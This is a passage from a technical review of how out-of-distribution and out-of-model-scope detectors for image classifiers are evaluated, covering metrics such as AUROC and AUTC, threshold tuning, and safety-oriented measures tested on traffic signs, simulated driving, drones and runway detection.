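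Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, take the area under each curve and average the two areas:

AUTC = (area under the false-alarm curve + area under the miss curve) / 2.

Lower is better. The best value, 0, requires every ID input to score 0 and every OOD input to score 1. Random scores give 0.5.

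Humblot-Renaux and colleagues invented two detectors that AUROC and AUTC rank in opposite order. The first has the better AUROC (99.0% versus 98.5%), but the second has the better AUTC (20.9% versus 27.1%, where lower is better). AUPR and FPR95 give the same ranking as AUROC. The researchers argue that the second detector may still be preferable in practice, because its ID and OOD scores are more clearly separated.

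Whether AUTC measures separation in a useful way is doubtful. An ID input with a score of 0.3 raises a false alarm at every threshold below 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to its side of the calculation. An OOD input with a score of 0.8 goes undetected at every threshold from 0.8 to 1, so it adds 0.2. Averaging over all inputs gives

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score) / 2.

In the tiny test the means are 0.3 and 0.6, so the AUTC is 0.35. The formula depends only on the gap between the two means, not on how much the scores overlap. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own simulations, one detector separates ID from OOD perfectly but has an AUTC of 42.7%. Three others have better AUTCs, between 31.9% and 41.0%, even though their AUROCs are only 84.7% and no threshold would make any of them free of errors.

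A more serious problem is that rescaling the scores can change the AUTC without changing any alarms, provided the developers convert the threshold in the same way. For example, a steep S-shaped function centred on 0.35 would keep the scores of the tiny test in order but move 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 close to 0 and the other five close to 1. The AUTC would improve from 0.35 to about 0.125. Multiplying every score by 0.1 would instead worsen it to 0.485. Rescaling can produce any AUTC between 0.125 and 0.5 for this detector.

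Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation, but it matters a great deal for scores such as energy, which have no natural range from 0 to 1, so someone must first choose how to convert them. If the lowest energy in the test data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a single image with an extreme energy can compress the other scores into a narrow range and distort the AUTC.

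The concern behind AUTC is still reasonable, because developers never find exactly the threshold they want. Reporting the detection rate at several false-alarm rates, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, is a more robust way to address it. Rescaling the scores does not affect those numbers, and they show how much the detection and false-alarm rates change when the threshold is misplaced.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP, for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. SNGP changes the network so that inputs far from the training data produce more uncertain outputs. The last column gives the share of OOD inputs each detector missed when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms. All values are percentages.

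| OOD inputs | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects) | ODIN | 99.1 | 33.6 | 4.3 |
| | SNGP | 97.4 | 26.4 | 14.1 |
| LSUN (scenes) | ODIN | 97.9 | 35.2 | 11.4 |
| | SNGP | 99.1 | 16.1 | 5.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ODIN | 89.9 | 40.4 | 50.9 |
| | SNGP | 99.1 | 18.3 | 5.0 |

On TinyImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses three times as many OOD inputs as the other detector. The detector with the higher AUROC misses fewer OOD inputs in all three tests, while the one with the better AUTC does so in only two. Three tests are few, but they give no reason to replace AUROC with AUTC.

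Humblot-Renaux and colleagues defend AUTC by observing that each detector's miss rate changed most with the threshold on the dataset where its AUTC was worst. But each detector's AUROC was also worst on that dataset, so AUROC would have identified the same dataset as a problem.

### Setting the threshold on ID data

When researchers calculate AUROC or an OOD-positive FPR95 separately for each OOD dataset, they implicitly allow a different threshold for each. But a car runs only one detector, and its threshold must be set before anyone knows whether the next strange input will be a Chinese sign or an advertisement. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend fixing one threshold on ID data, or on a separate set of OOD inputs, and keeping it for every test. This advice is sound whatever one thinks of AUTC.

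A threshold set from ID data alone is usually the 95th percentile of the scores on held-out familiar inputs. This only estimates the threshold that would give a 5% false-alarm rate on new inputs. With 1,000 held-out signs, the real false-alarm rate on new signs of the same kind would usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With only 100, it could easily be 1% or 9%.

Some developers instead set the threshold at the highest score in the held-out data. This threshold tends to rise as they add data, which lowers the false-alarm rate but can also sharply lower the detection rate. The chance that a new familiar input scores above the highest of n earlier ones is 1 in n + 1, so 1,000 held-out signs give a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

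### Setting the threshold with OOD examples

If OOD examples are available, developers can choose the threshold that best balances the two kinds of mistake. Researchers sometimes do this on the test data, for example by trying every threshold and reporting the highest F1. In the tiny test, the best F1 is 0.89, with a threshold between 0.3 and 0.4. But finding that threshold requires knowing which test inputs are OOD, and a deployed system doesn't have that information about its inputs.

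The best threshold also changes with the share of OOD inputs. With ten ID inputs at each of the four ID scores, a threshold of 0.35 would raise ten false alarms and F1 would fall to 0.44. The best threshold would then be 0.65, which gives an F1 of 0.67 but misses half of the OOD inputs. The best F1 on a test set is therefore an upper limit for that mixture of inputs, and the detector may not reach it in deployment.

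A threshold fitted to the OOD data can give very different error rates from a realistic one set from ID data. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fitted ODIN's threshold to house numbers so that both error rates were equal, ODIN wrongly flagged 18.5% of the ID pictures and missed 18.5% of the house numbers. With the threshold set from ID data, it wrongly flagged 5% of the ID pictures and missed 51% of the house numbers.

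Results are more trustworthy when the threshold is tuned on one set of examples and tested on another. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how much the contents of the tuning set matter. They built 24 detectors from three ID datasets of small images, two networks for each dataset, and four scores (MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-box). They tested each detector against nine threats: three datasets of novel classes, three kinds of distortion such as blur, and three adversarial attacks. Each detector had to flag the classifier's errors, whether or not the input was novel.

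For each threat, they compared four tuning sets:

- ID pictures only
- ID pictures and examples of the threat the detector would face in the test
- ID pictures and examples of the other eight threats
- ID pictures and examples of all nine threats

Dang and colleagues used separate images for tuning and testing, and at first chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning set. In 116 of 864 runs, that threshold was so low that the detector rejected every test input. Choosing a threshold by F1 makes this more likely when positives are common, because F1 ignores true negatives.

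They tried two remedies. One was to copy examples of the rarer class until the two classes were roughly balanced, then compute F1. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean, the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of negatives that pass. A detector that flags everything lets no negatives pass, so its g-mean is 0. In the tests, balanced F1 generally led to fewer missed errors and the g-mean to fewer false alarms.

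Thresholds worked best when the tuning set included the threat that appeared in the test. Tuning with examples of other threats gave better results than tuning on ID pictures alone when the threshold came from balanced F1, but worse results when it came from the g-mean. When Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each approach, ID pictures alone gave higher g-means in the test, and there was no significant difference in F1. Once the tuning set contained the eight other threats, adding the one used in the test made no significant difference.

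They explain this with one detector that faced an adversarial attack. The scores of right and wrong answers covered a much wider range on the mixture of unrelated threats than in the test, which made the balanced-F1 threshold too low and the g-mean threshold too high.

The statistical tests use ranks, so they show which method usually won but not by how much. The advice to tune on ID images alone with the g-mean works only because the detector was meant to catch classification errors. The classifier gets some ID images wrong, and those images are the positives. If a detector is meant to catch novel inputs instead, ID data contain no positives and the g-mean cannot be calculated.

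Dang and colleagues also found that thresholds tuned with the g-mean had better F1 scores and g-means than the standard threshold, which lets 95% of correct answers pass. The standard threshold had better precision and fewer false alarms, as it was bound to, so it still suits some uses. For example, a carmaker that has promised at most 5% false alarms can't exceed that limit to get a better F1 score or g-mean.

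### One threshold for each class

A single quantile controls the overall false-alarm rate only while the class proportions stay the same. Those proportions changed on the mountain road, which had many warning signs. Researchers call this kind of change label shift.

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes setting a separate threshold for each class. Developers group the held-out ID inputs by the class the classifier assigns to them and set each group's threshold at the 95% quantile of its scores. In use, the detector applies the threshold for the predicted class. If each class has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the overall rate stays near 5% whatever the mix of signs on the road.

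One experiment used a classifier trained on 43 classes of German traffic signs. A single threshold on the energy score should have produced false alarms on about 5% of signs, but the rate was 25% in the worst class and zero in the best. With a nearest-neighbour score, the rate in the worst class was 67.5%. A one-class support vector machine flagged more than 99% of the signs in one class, so a driver would almost never have seen that sign on the display. With a separate threshold for each class, the false-alarm rate was between 5% and 6.7% in every class for all three methods.

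The improvement would probably be smaller on new signs, because the experiment seems to have measured false-alarm rates on the same pictures it used to set the thresholds. On CIFAR-10, which has about 1,000 test pictures per class, the share of ID pictures that passed had a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points across the ten classes. If the pictures had been new to the detector, chance alone would have produced about 0.7 points. The paper acknowledges that rare classes are the hardest case. With 60 held-out signs in a class, the standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is almost three percentage points.

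Separate thresholds can also raise or lower the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. For the traffic-sign classifier, the average miss rate rose from 32% to 34% with the energy score and from 49% to 61% with nearest neighbours, but fell from 50% to 40% with the maximum softmax probability. For a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes, it rose from 58% to 66% with the energy score. The method is worth trying where the mixture of classes varies from place to place, but it doesn't correct for fog or a dirty lens, which can change the scores within every class.

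### When a good ranking leads to late alarms

Mittag and colleagues show that a detector's results can depend heavily on the threshold even when its ranking is good. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to choose a series of actions. In the demonstration, an agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The researchers fitted eight detectors on 30 normal flights, then ran 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or an engine control that sticks. Each fault began a third of the way into the flight.

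A detector scores every step of a flight, so its AUROC depends on the choice of normal steps for comparison. Some detectors' scores drift upward during any flight. One of these detectors, which measures how quickly similar flight paths diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it. When they compared the same post-fault steps with equally late steps of normal flights, its average AUROC was 0.54. They used this stricter comparison for their main results.

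For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest OOD-positive FPR95. The exception was a fault that changed the craft's motion only when the main engine fired. PEDM, a detector that predicts the craft's next state and scores the size of its error, had the best AUROC for that fault, at 0.64. A detector that uses statistics of the most recent steps had the best FPR95, at 76% against PEDM's 88%, but its AUROC was 0.49, about the same as guessing. The best detector can therefore depend on the measure, though neither of these two would be useful for this fault.

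FPR95 can differ widely at almost the same AUROC. When the craft moved too far at every step, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and an FPR95 of 17%. When the engine control was stuck, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR95 of 51%.

The largest discrepancy appeared once the detectors used real thresholds. PEDM had the best average AUROC and FPR95, yet it was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. On average it took 272 of the 334 steps that remained after the fault began, counting flights without an alarm as the full 334. It was slow because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile instead, so the differences in delay partly reflect how the thresholds were set, not just the detectors. When the craft moved too far at every step, the detector based on recent statistics had an AUROC of 0.90, only slightly lower than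 PEDM's, but raised its alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

False alarms shorten the detection delay, so a short delay is not by itself a sign of quality. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would raise its first after about 20 steps on average. In one test, the craft's recorded sensor readings lagged. The fastest detector took 73 steps to raise an alarm, but with an AUROC of 0.53 it could hardly tell the lagged readings from normal ones.

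## Should the detector be judged by novelty, by the classifier's errors or by harm?

Before anyone can compute a detection rate or an AUROC, they have to decide which inputs deserve an alarm. There are three candidates:

- Novelty: an alarm is right if the input is OOD.
- Errors: an alarm is right if the classifier's answer is wrong, whether the input is ID or OOD. Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection.
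- Harm: an alarm is right if the car and the people around it are better off for it.

On the sign reader's 10,000 test signs, the first two already disagree about what a perfect detector would do.

| Detector | OOD signs flagged | German signs flagged | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 700 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 880 of 1,900 | 270 of 8,100 |
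| Perfect by novelty | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 9,000 | 1,000 of 1,900 | 0 of 8,100 |
| Perfect by errors | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 1,900 of 1,900 | 0 of 8,100 |

A perfect OOD detector stops only 53% of the wrong answers, not much more than detector A's 46%, because it lets through all 900 German signs that the classifier misreads. Conversely, a detector that flagged every wrong answer and nothing else would have a false-alarm rate of 10% when scored by novelty, twice that of detector A.

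### The argument for errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should score detectors by the classifier's errors. A detector withholds answers to keep wrong ones out of the rest of the system, and they see OOD detection as only a proxy for that job. Using this proxy means assuming that a classifier works well on data like its training data and badly on everything else.

Guérin and colleagues first object that OOD has no sharp boundary. The training data are a sample from a distribution that nobody can write down. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps and gave them to a ResNet-34, a mid-sized image network. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These accuracies don't show at which step the pictures become OOD.

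They also cite a finding that new images almost always lie outside the convex hull of the training images (the region one can reach by averaging them), and conclude that only the training images are unambiguously ID. This goes too far, because a new image drawn from the same distribution is ID by definition, wherever it lies. The practical difficulty is that one can't tell from a single image which distribution it came from.

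Even if everyone agreed on which pictures count as OOD, two problems would remain. At a brightness factor of 2, the network still classifies four in five pictures correctly, and a perfect OOD detector that counted pictures this bright as OOD would withhold all of those correct answers. The network also misclassifies 6.3% of the original pictures, and the same detector would let all of those errors through.

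So Guérin and colleagues define the target by the classifier instead. The scope of a classifier f is the set of inputs it answers correctly,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. The perfect detector raises an alarm on every input outside D_f and on no others. Another classifier has another scope, so the same foggy stop sign may deserve an alarm in one car and not in the next.

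This definition is only as clear as the correct answer, although they call it unambiguous. They ask whether a dog in a badly overexposed picture is still a dog. If nobody can tell, we can't know whether the classifier is wrong to answer "dog".

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To measure the gap between the two targets, Guérin and colleagues tested a DenseNet and a ResNet with each of their 27 OOD sets, which gave 54 scenarios. They knew which pictures were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector by flagging exactly those.

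In the 18 scenarios with novel classes, the simulated detector stopped a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It did worse on distortions and adversarial attacks because the classifier gets some of those OOD pictures right, so its mistakes on familiar pictures make up a larger share of its errors.

The 93% is not a property of any detector. If π is the OOD share, e is the classifier's error rate on ID inputs and all OOD inputs belong to novel classes, then a perfect OOD detector stops

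π / (π + (1 − π)e)

of all errors. The ResNet-34 that misread 6.3% of its familiar pictures would have 94% of its errors stopped on a test with equal numbers of familiar and novel pictures. If only 1% of the inputs were novel, the share would be 14%. The experiment therefore understates the problem for roads where unknown signs are rare, since nearly all the errors there are on familiar signs.

Guérin and colleagues also tested six real detectors: the Mahalanobis score, Outside-the-box, and both MSP and energy with and without ReAct, a technique that clips unusually large values inside the network. They compared every pair across the 54 scenarios, once by novelty and once by errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for novel inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see with errors as the target.

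The comparison has limits. Outside-the-box needs no threshold, while the other five ran at the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data. The statistical tests also used ranks, which don't show how large the differences were.

The choice of target can also change how developers build a detector. Outside-the-box sets its normal range from the training pictures, but a ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. Guérin and colleagues reasoned that a detector of errors should not use such pictures to set the normal range. Leaving them out takes almost no extra work and raised the average recall of errors slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding.

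### Model-specific and human-centric evaluation

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose nearly the same target in response to a dispute about covariate shift. They argue that a detector should reject the foggy stop signs that the classifier misreads, whereas some researchers want it to accept every foggy stop sign and others want it to reject them all.

Their evidence comes from classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, an ordinary ResNet-50 got 36% right. A ResNet-50 trained by the CLIP method, on a much more varied collection of captioned pictures, got 61% right, and a larger CLIP model got 88%. A detector that accepted all these pictures would let through the ordinary ResNet-50's errors on 64% of them, while one that rejected them all would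 discard the larger CLIP model's correct answers on 88%. Covariate shift is therefore a worse proxy for error when the classifier is stronger.

Averly and Chao report separate results for correctly classified ID inputs, misclassified ID inputs, covariate shift and novel classes. Applied to detector A, this breakdown shows that it lets through 80% of the misread German signs, compared with 30% of the unknown signs, a weakness that its detection rate hides.

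They also set the threshold so that 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs get through, instead of 95% of all ID inputs. Detector A currently flags 270 of the 8,100 correctly classified German signs, or 3.3%. Under the new rule, its developers could lower the threshold until it flagged 405 of them, or 5%, and it would catch more errors and probably more unknown signs. In the experiment, the new rule let through a smaller share of novel-class pictures for all five scores tested.

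No score was best for every kind of input. For novel classes, the best score depended on the classifier. For misclassified in-distribution inputs, MSP outperformed the four newer scores on every classifier, and it was generally the best at separating correct from incorrect predictions under covariate shift.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) offers an explanation. To avoid errors, a system should withhold an answer when the probability of the most likely class is too low. To detect novelty, it should withhold an answer when the density ratio p(x | in) / p(x | out) is too low, meaning the input is much more typical of OOD data than of ID data. A worn German sign that could equally well read 30 or 80 looks like thousands of others in the training data, so its density ratio is high and the second rule lets it through, even though the classifier will get it wrong half the time. Methods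 that train a network to separate ID from OOD inputs also tend to narrow the gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers, which makes errors harder to find.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, want a detector to reject any answer that differs from what a person would expect. They take the human-made labels of the test data as that expectation, so in practice this is again error detection. They show that the choice of target can reverse the ranking of two detectors. When they counted all ImageNet validation pictures as ID, MSP's FPR95 on a ResNet-50 was 27.5 points worse than that of GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients. When they counted only the correctly classified pictures as ID and kept the same OOD pictures, MSP's FPR95 was 16.6 points better.

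Their measure is the detection error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong. They set the threshold to let through 95% or 99% of the correctly classified training pictures. Detector A's rate would be 12.9%, from 1,020 missed errors and 270 right answers withheld. Zhu and colleagues tested nine scores, on 45 classifiers and eight datasets in all, and concluded that no score consistently beat MSP by much and that the field may have overestimated its progress.

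The measure is flawed because a detector that flags every picture can beat real detectors on it. Such a detector would make no mistakes on four of the eight datasets, which contain only novel classes. On the other four, it would be wrong exactly as often as the classifier is right. With a classifier called VGG19, the Mahalanobis score let nearly every picture through, so its error rates on those four datasets were close to the classifier's own, at about 28%, 51%, 40% and 66%. Given these rates, flagging every picture would produce an average error rate of about 27% over the eight datasets. The best average among the nine scores at the 99% setting was MSP's, at 31.8%. A single error rate for a mixture of datasets therefore needs the same caution as accuracy does.

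### The argument for novelty

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) gives the example of an English phone assistant that is given speech in another language and produces an English sentence almost unrelated to what the person said. A test on familiar data gives some assurance about more data of the same kind, but none about other data, where the classifier's answers can be arbitrarily bad. On this view, a system must check whether an input is familiar before relying on any estimate of how often the classifier is right.

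A classifier may also be right about a strange input by luck. At a brightness factor of 4, the ResNet-34 classified 37.9% of the pictures correctly. If it recognised some pictures and guessed evenly among the ten classes on the rest, it recognised 31% of them, and nearly a fifth of its right answers were lucky guesses. When the detector is judged by the classifier's errors, an alarm on a lucky guess counts as a mistake.

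This objection matters less than it seems in a large test, because a classifier that guesses is wrong far more often than it is right, so a detector that lets the guesses through will score worse. The objection is more serious when the unfamiliar inputs in use differ from those in the test. A sign reader trained on German signs might get most Austrian signs right because they look similar, but that would be no reason to trust it in Japan.

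*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) deals with unsupported answers by defining "out-of-model-scope" differently. It counts an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that the network's final stage relies on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, however high its confidence. This would also discard answers that are right by luck, which Guérin and colleagues' definition would keep.

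Another argument for novelty is practical. Developers can count errors only where they know the correct answers. A carmaker that records a thousand hours of driving in Norway immediately has pictures from outside its German training data, but someone must label the signs before anyone can count the classifier's errors on them. (Labelling by origin is cheap but crude, since many of those signs will belong to classes the classifier knows.)

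Engineers can also specify and test an input check separately from the classifier. Dario and colleagues want OOD monitors to use only the input and perhaps accompanying data, such as the camera's position. If an alarm comes from the network's features or outputs, engineers can't tell whether the input was strange or the network processed an ordinary one incorrectly. Under this definition, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis are OMS monitors, although their inventors presented them as OOD detectors.

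An alarm about novelty can be useful even when the classifier was right. Hodge and colleagues describe OOD detectors that detect shifts in the data as a whole and can prompt developers to retrain the model and revise its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. A driver gains nothing when the display withholds a correctly read stop sign in fog, but if the car records hundreds of such alarms each winter, the carmaker learns that its training data contained too little fog.

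These are good reasons to have a novelty monitor and to score it by novelty, but weaker reasons to score a gate that way. The driver is worse off whenever the gate withholds a right answer, and it doesn't help the driver to know that a wrong answer came from a familiar sign.

### Do the usual detectors measure novelty at all?

Guérin and colleagues object to novelty as a target, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the scores used to detect it, because they don't test whether an input came from a different distribution. A softmax or energy score measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its own classes to choose, and a feature-based score measures how far an input lies from the training data in the features the classifier has learned.

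A classifier only needs features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign of novelty. Many ImageNet pictures are plainly ID but show several objects, so the classifier is unsure which label to give. Scores based on the logits separated these pictures from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers are also often confident on novel inputs. Across 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that let 95% of ID pictures through also let through more than 60% of the OOD pictures on average.

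Li and colleagues found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual 95% threshold, the detector accepted more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly. If the detector is judged by novelty, every SNLI example it accepted counts as a miss, but if it is judged by the classifier's errors, only the ones the model got wrong do.

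To see how much detectors could improve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. It still made mistakes on difficult OOD sets, and its AUROC fell more than 5 points short of perfect even with features from a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14. They call this shortfall irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features.

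Modelling the inputs without a classifier does not solve the problem either, because the best novelty score depends on what the OOD inputs will be. In their simplest example, ID inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. A score from an exact model of the ID data treats −2 and 2 as equally novel, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A much worse model of the ID data, centred far to the left, gives larger numbers higher novelty scores, and its AUROC is about 0.92. Nobody could have deliberately chosen the second model without knowing that the OOD inputs would be larger.

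Attempts to fix the classifier also had drawbacks. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of OOD images. It improved the detection of most novel classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under covariate shift. Li and colleagues see a conflict here, since developers usually want fog and blur to have little effect on a network's outputs, but the smaller the effect, the harder it is to detect fog and blur from those outputs.

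They also tried adding a "something else" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It then put bottles and cans in that class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Li and colleagues describe the use of ordinary classifiers for OOD detection as fundamentally flawed. Their criticism fairly explains why the detectors fail on inputs that resemble familiar ones, such as the Chinese sign, but the detectors often identify OOD inputs correctly even though the classifiers were trained for a different task. In the tests by Urrea-Castaño and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score caught 99.7% of texture photographs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The criticism also gives another reason to score such detectors by the classifier's errors, since a classifier's uncertainty about its own labels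 bears more directly on whether its answer is wrong than on where the input came from.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Counting errors treats all wrong answers alike. Guerin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one that argued for errors, point out that mistaking "speed limit 30" for "speed limit 20" is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for "speed limit 30". They propose to score what happens after the classifier's answer. One number, the safety return, adds up how safe the system is from that moment on. Another, the mission return, adds up how much of its task it completes. They average both over the situations the system is meant to handle and compare:

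- Safety Gain = safety return with the detector − safety return without it.
- Residual Hazard = safety return with an ideal classifier − safety return with the real classifier and its detector.
- Availability Cost = mission return without the detector − mission return with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the classifier on its own.

If all errors are equally bad, the safety return of a picture is 0 when a wrong answer gets through and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 when the detector withholds a right answer and 1 otherwise. The three measures then reduce to the shares of inputs given earlier. For detector A, the Safety Gain is 0.088, the Residual Hazard is 0.102 and the Availability Cost is 0.027.

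The same formulas can score novelty if every OOD input is treated as a hazard and every ID input as safe. Detector A would then have a Safety Gain of 0.070, a Residual Hazard of 0.030 and an Availability Cost of 0.045. It appears to leave less than a third as much hazard because this version ignores the 720 misread German signs that the detector lets through.

The result can change further if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose errors that only slow the car down count a tenth as much as other errors, and 800 of the 880 errors that detector A stops are of this kind. Detector A's Safety Gain then falls from 0.088 to 0.016.

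#### A simulated car and a drone

Guerin and colleagues tested the difference in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and a neural network must detect them in the camera image so that the car can brake. The monitor checks for low contrast and for objects that appear suddenly and implausibly, and any alarm stops the car at once. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain, sun flare and missing parts of the image.

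| What they counted | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little loss when the results were counted by errors, but when they were counted by accidents, it removed half of the hazard and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The results differ mainly because an alarm affects more than one picture. Once the car stopped, it stayed stopped until the end of the run, so one false alarm near the start prevented nearly the whole trip.

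The 0.800 depends heavily on that rule. A car that drove on after a few seconds would have a much lower figure, and the figure also includes time lost to justified stops. The safety result rests on only eight accidents (15% of 53 runs), of which the monitor prevented four. But the test shows that a monitor with few false alarms per picture can still make a car nearly useless.

In their other test, a drone that can no longer determine its position has to make an emergency landing in a city. A network labels the camera image and proposes landing sites without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each site again at higher resolution and rejects those that seem to contain something forbidden. If no site remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

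A false alarm can cause harm here, because if the monitor rejects the only good site, the drone may land on a road. An evaluation that counts only unsafe sites misses this. On 420 pictures, that evaluation gave a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195. When Guerin and colleagues instead compared where the drone would land with and without the monitor, the Safety Gain was 0.108 and the Residual Hazard was 0.212.

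The drop is smaller than it looks, because the two pairs of values seem to be on different scales. The first pair adds up to 1, so its values are probably shares of the unsafe sites. The second pair adds up to 0.320, and the monitor removed about 34% of that hazard. A fairer comparison is therefore 80% against 34%, which is still a large difference.

A carmaker ultimately cares about harm, but harm is the hardest target to compute. The evaluator has to model the brakes, the driver and the other traffic, and decide how many minutes of standing still are as bad as one collision. The result applies only to that system. Guerin and colleagues also doubt that any evaluation for safety-critical uses can be independent of the model and its application.

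### Three monitors for one runway

Dario and colleagues keep several targets apart and give each its own monitor. Their runway system checks each picture in a fixed order:

- The monitor for the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was designed for, compares the aircraft's position and angles with fixed limits. For example, the distance to the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles.
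- The OOD monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the picture. It raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- The OMS monitor runs after the runway model and compares its logits with the range recorded for correct detections in training. It uses the trick of leaving out misclassified training examples.

The researchers tuned the runway model, a small network, on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways. The 2,212 undistorted test pictures show 79 other runways. They scored all three monitors by the model's errors. The last two columns below convert the results from shares of all pictures into shares of the model's wrong and right answers.

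| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
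| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than random alarms at detecting errors. The ODD monitor flagged a fifth of the pictures, and the model was wrong on 22% of those, compared with 20% of the rest. So the model worked almost as well outside its specified conditions as inside them. Only the OMS monitor flagged wrong answers much more often than right ones.

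Dario and colleagues found that their monitors' combined Safety Gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains, and they take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that raised alarms at random and independently, each as often as its real counterpart, would together have a Safety Gain of about 0.086, not far below the measured 0.097.

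For the second test, they added five kinds of distortion at three strengths to the same pictures. The distortions did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so they left out the ODD monitor. The values below are percentages of the pictures. Each cell under a monitor gives its Safety Gain and then its Availability Cost. The Residual Hazard is the error rate in the second column minus the Safety Gain, up to rounding.

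| Distortion | Errors without a monitor | OOD | OMS | OOD + OMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1 | 23.8 / 57.2 | 6.6 / 8.5 | 24.8 / 58.9 |
| Brightness, medium | 45.1 | 44.6 / 53.7 | 12.8 / 9.0 | 44.7 / 53.9 |
| Brightness, large | 60.5 | 60.5 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 9.8 | 60.5 / 39.5 |
| Defocus blur, small | 24.6 | 7.3 / 26.7 | 5.5 / 8.2 | 10.5 / 31.7 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 / 57.9 | 9.4 / 11.6 | 42.1 / 57.9 |
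| Defocus blur, large | 61.6 | 61.6 / 38.4 | 13.0 / 15.4 | 61.6 / 38.4 |
| Fog, small | 24.2 | 8.9 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 7.6 | 11.5 / 35.1 |
| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 19.9 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 8.6 | 21.1 / 60.2 |
| Fog, large | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 9.0 | 28.4 / 67.2 |
| Frosted blur, small | 27.2 | 5.2 / 14.4 | 4.9 / 9.2 | 8.9 / 21.8 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 | 11.2 / 21.4 |
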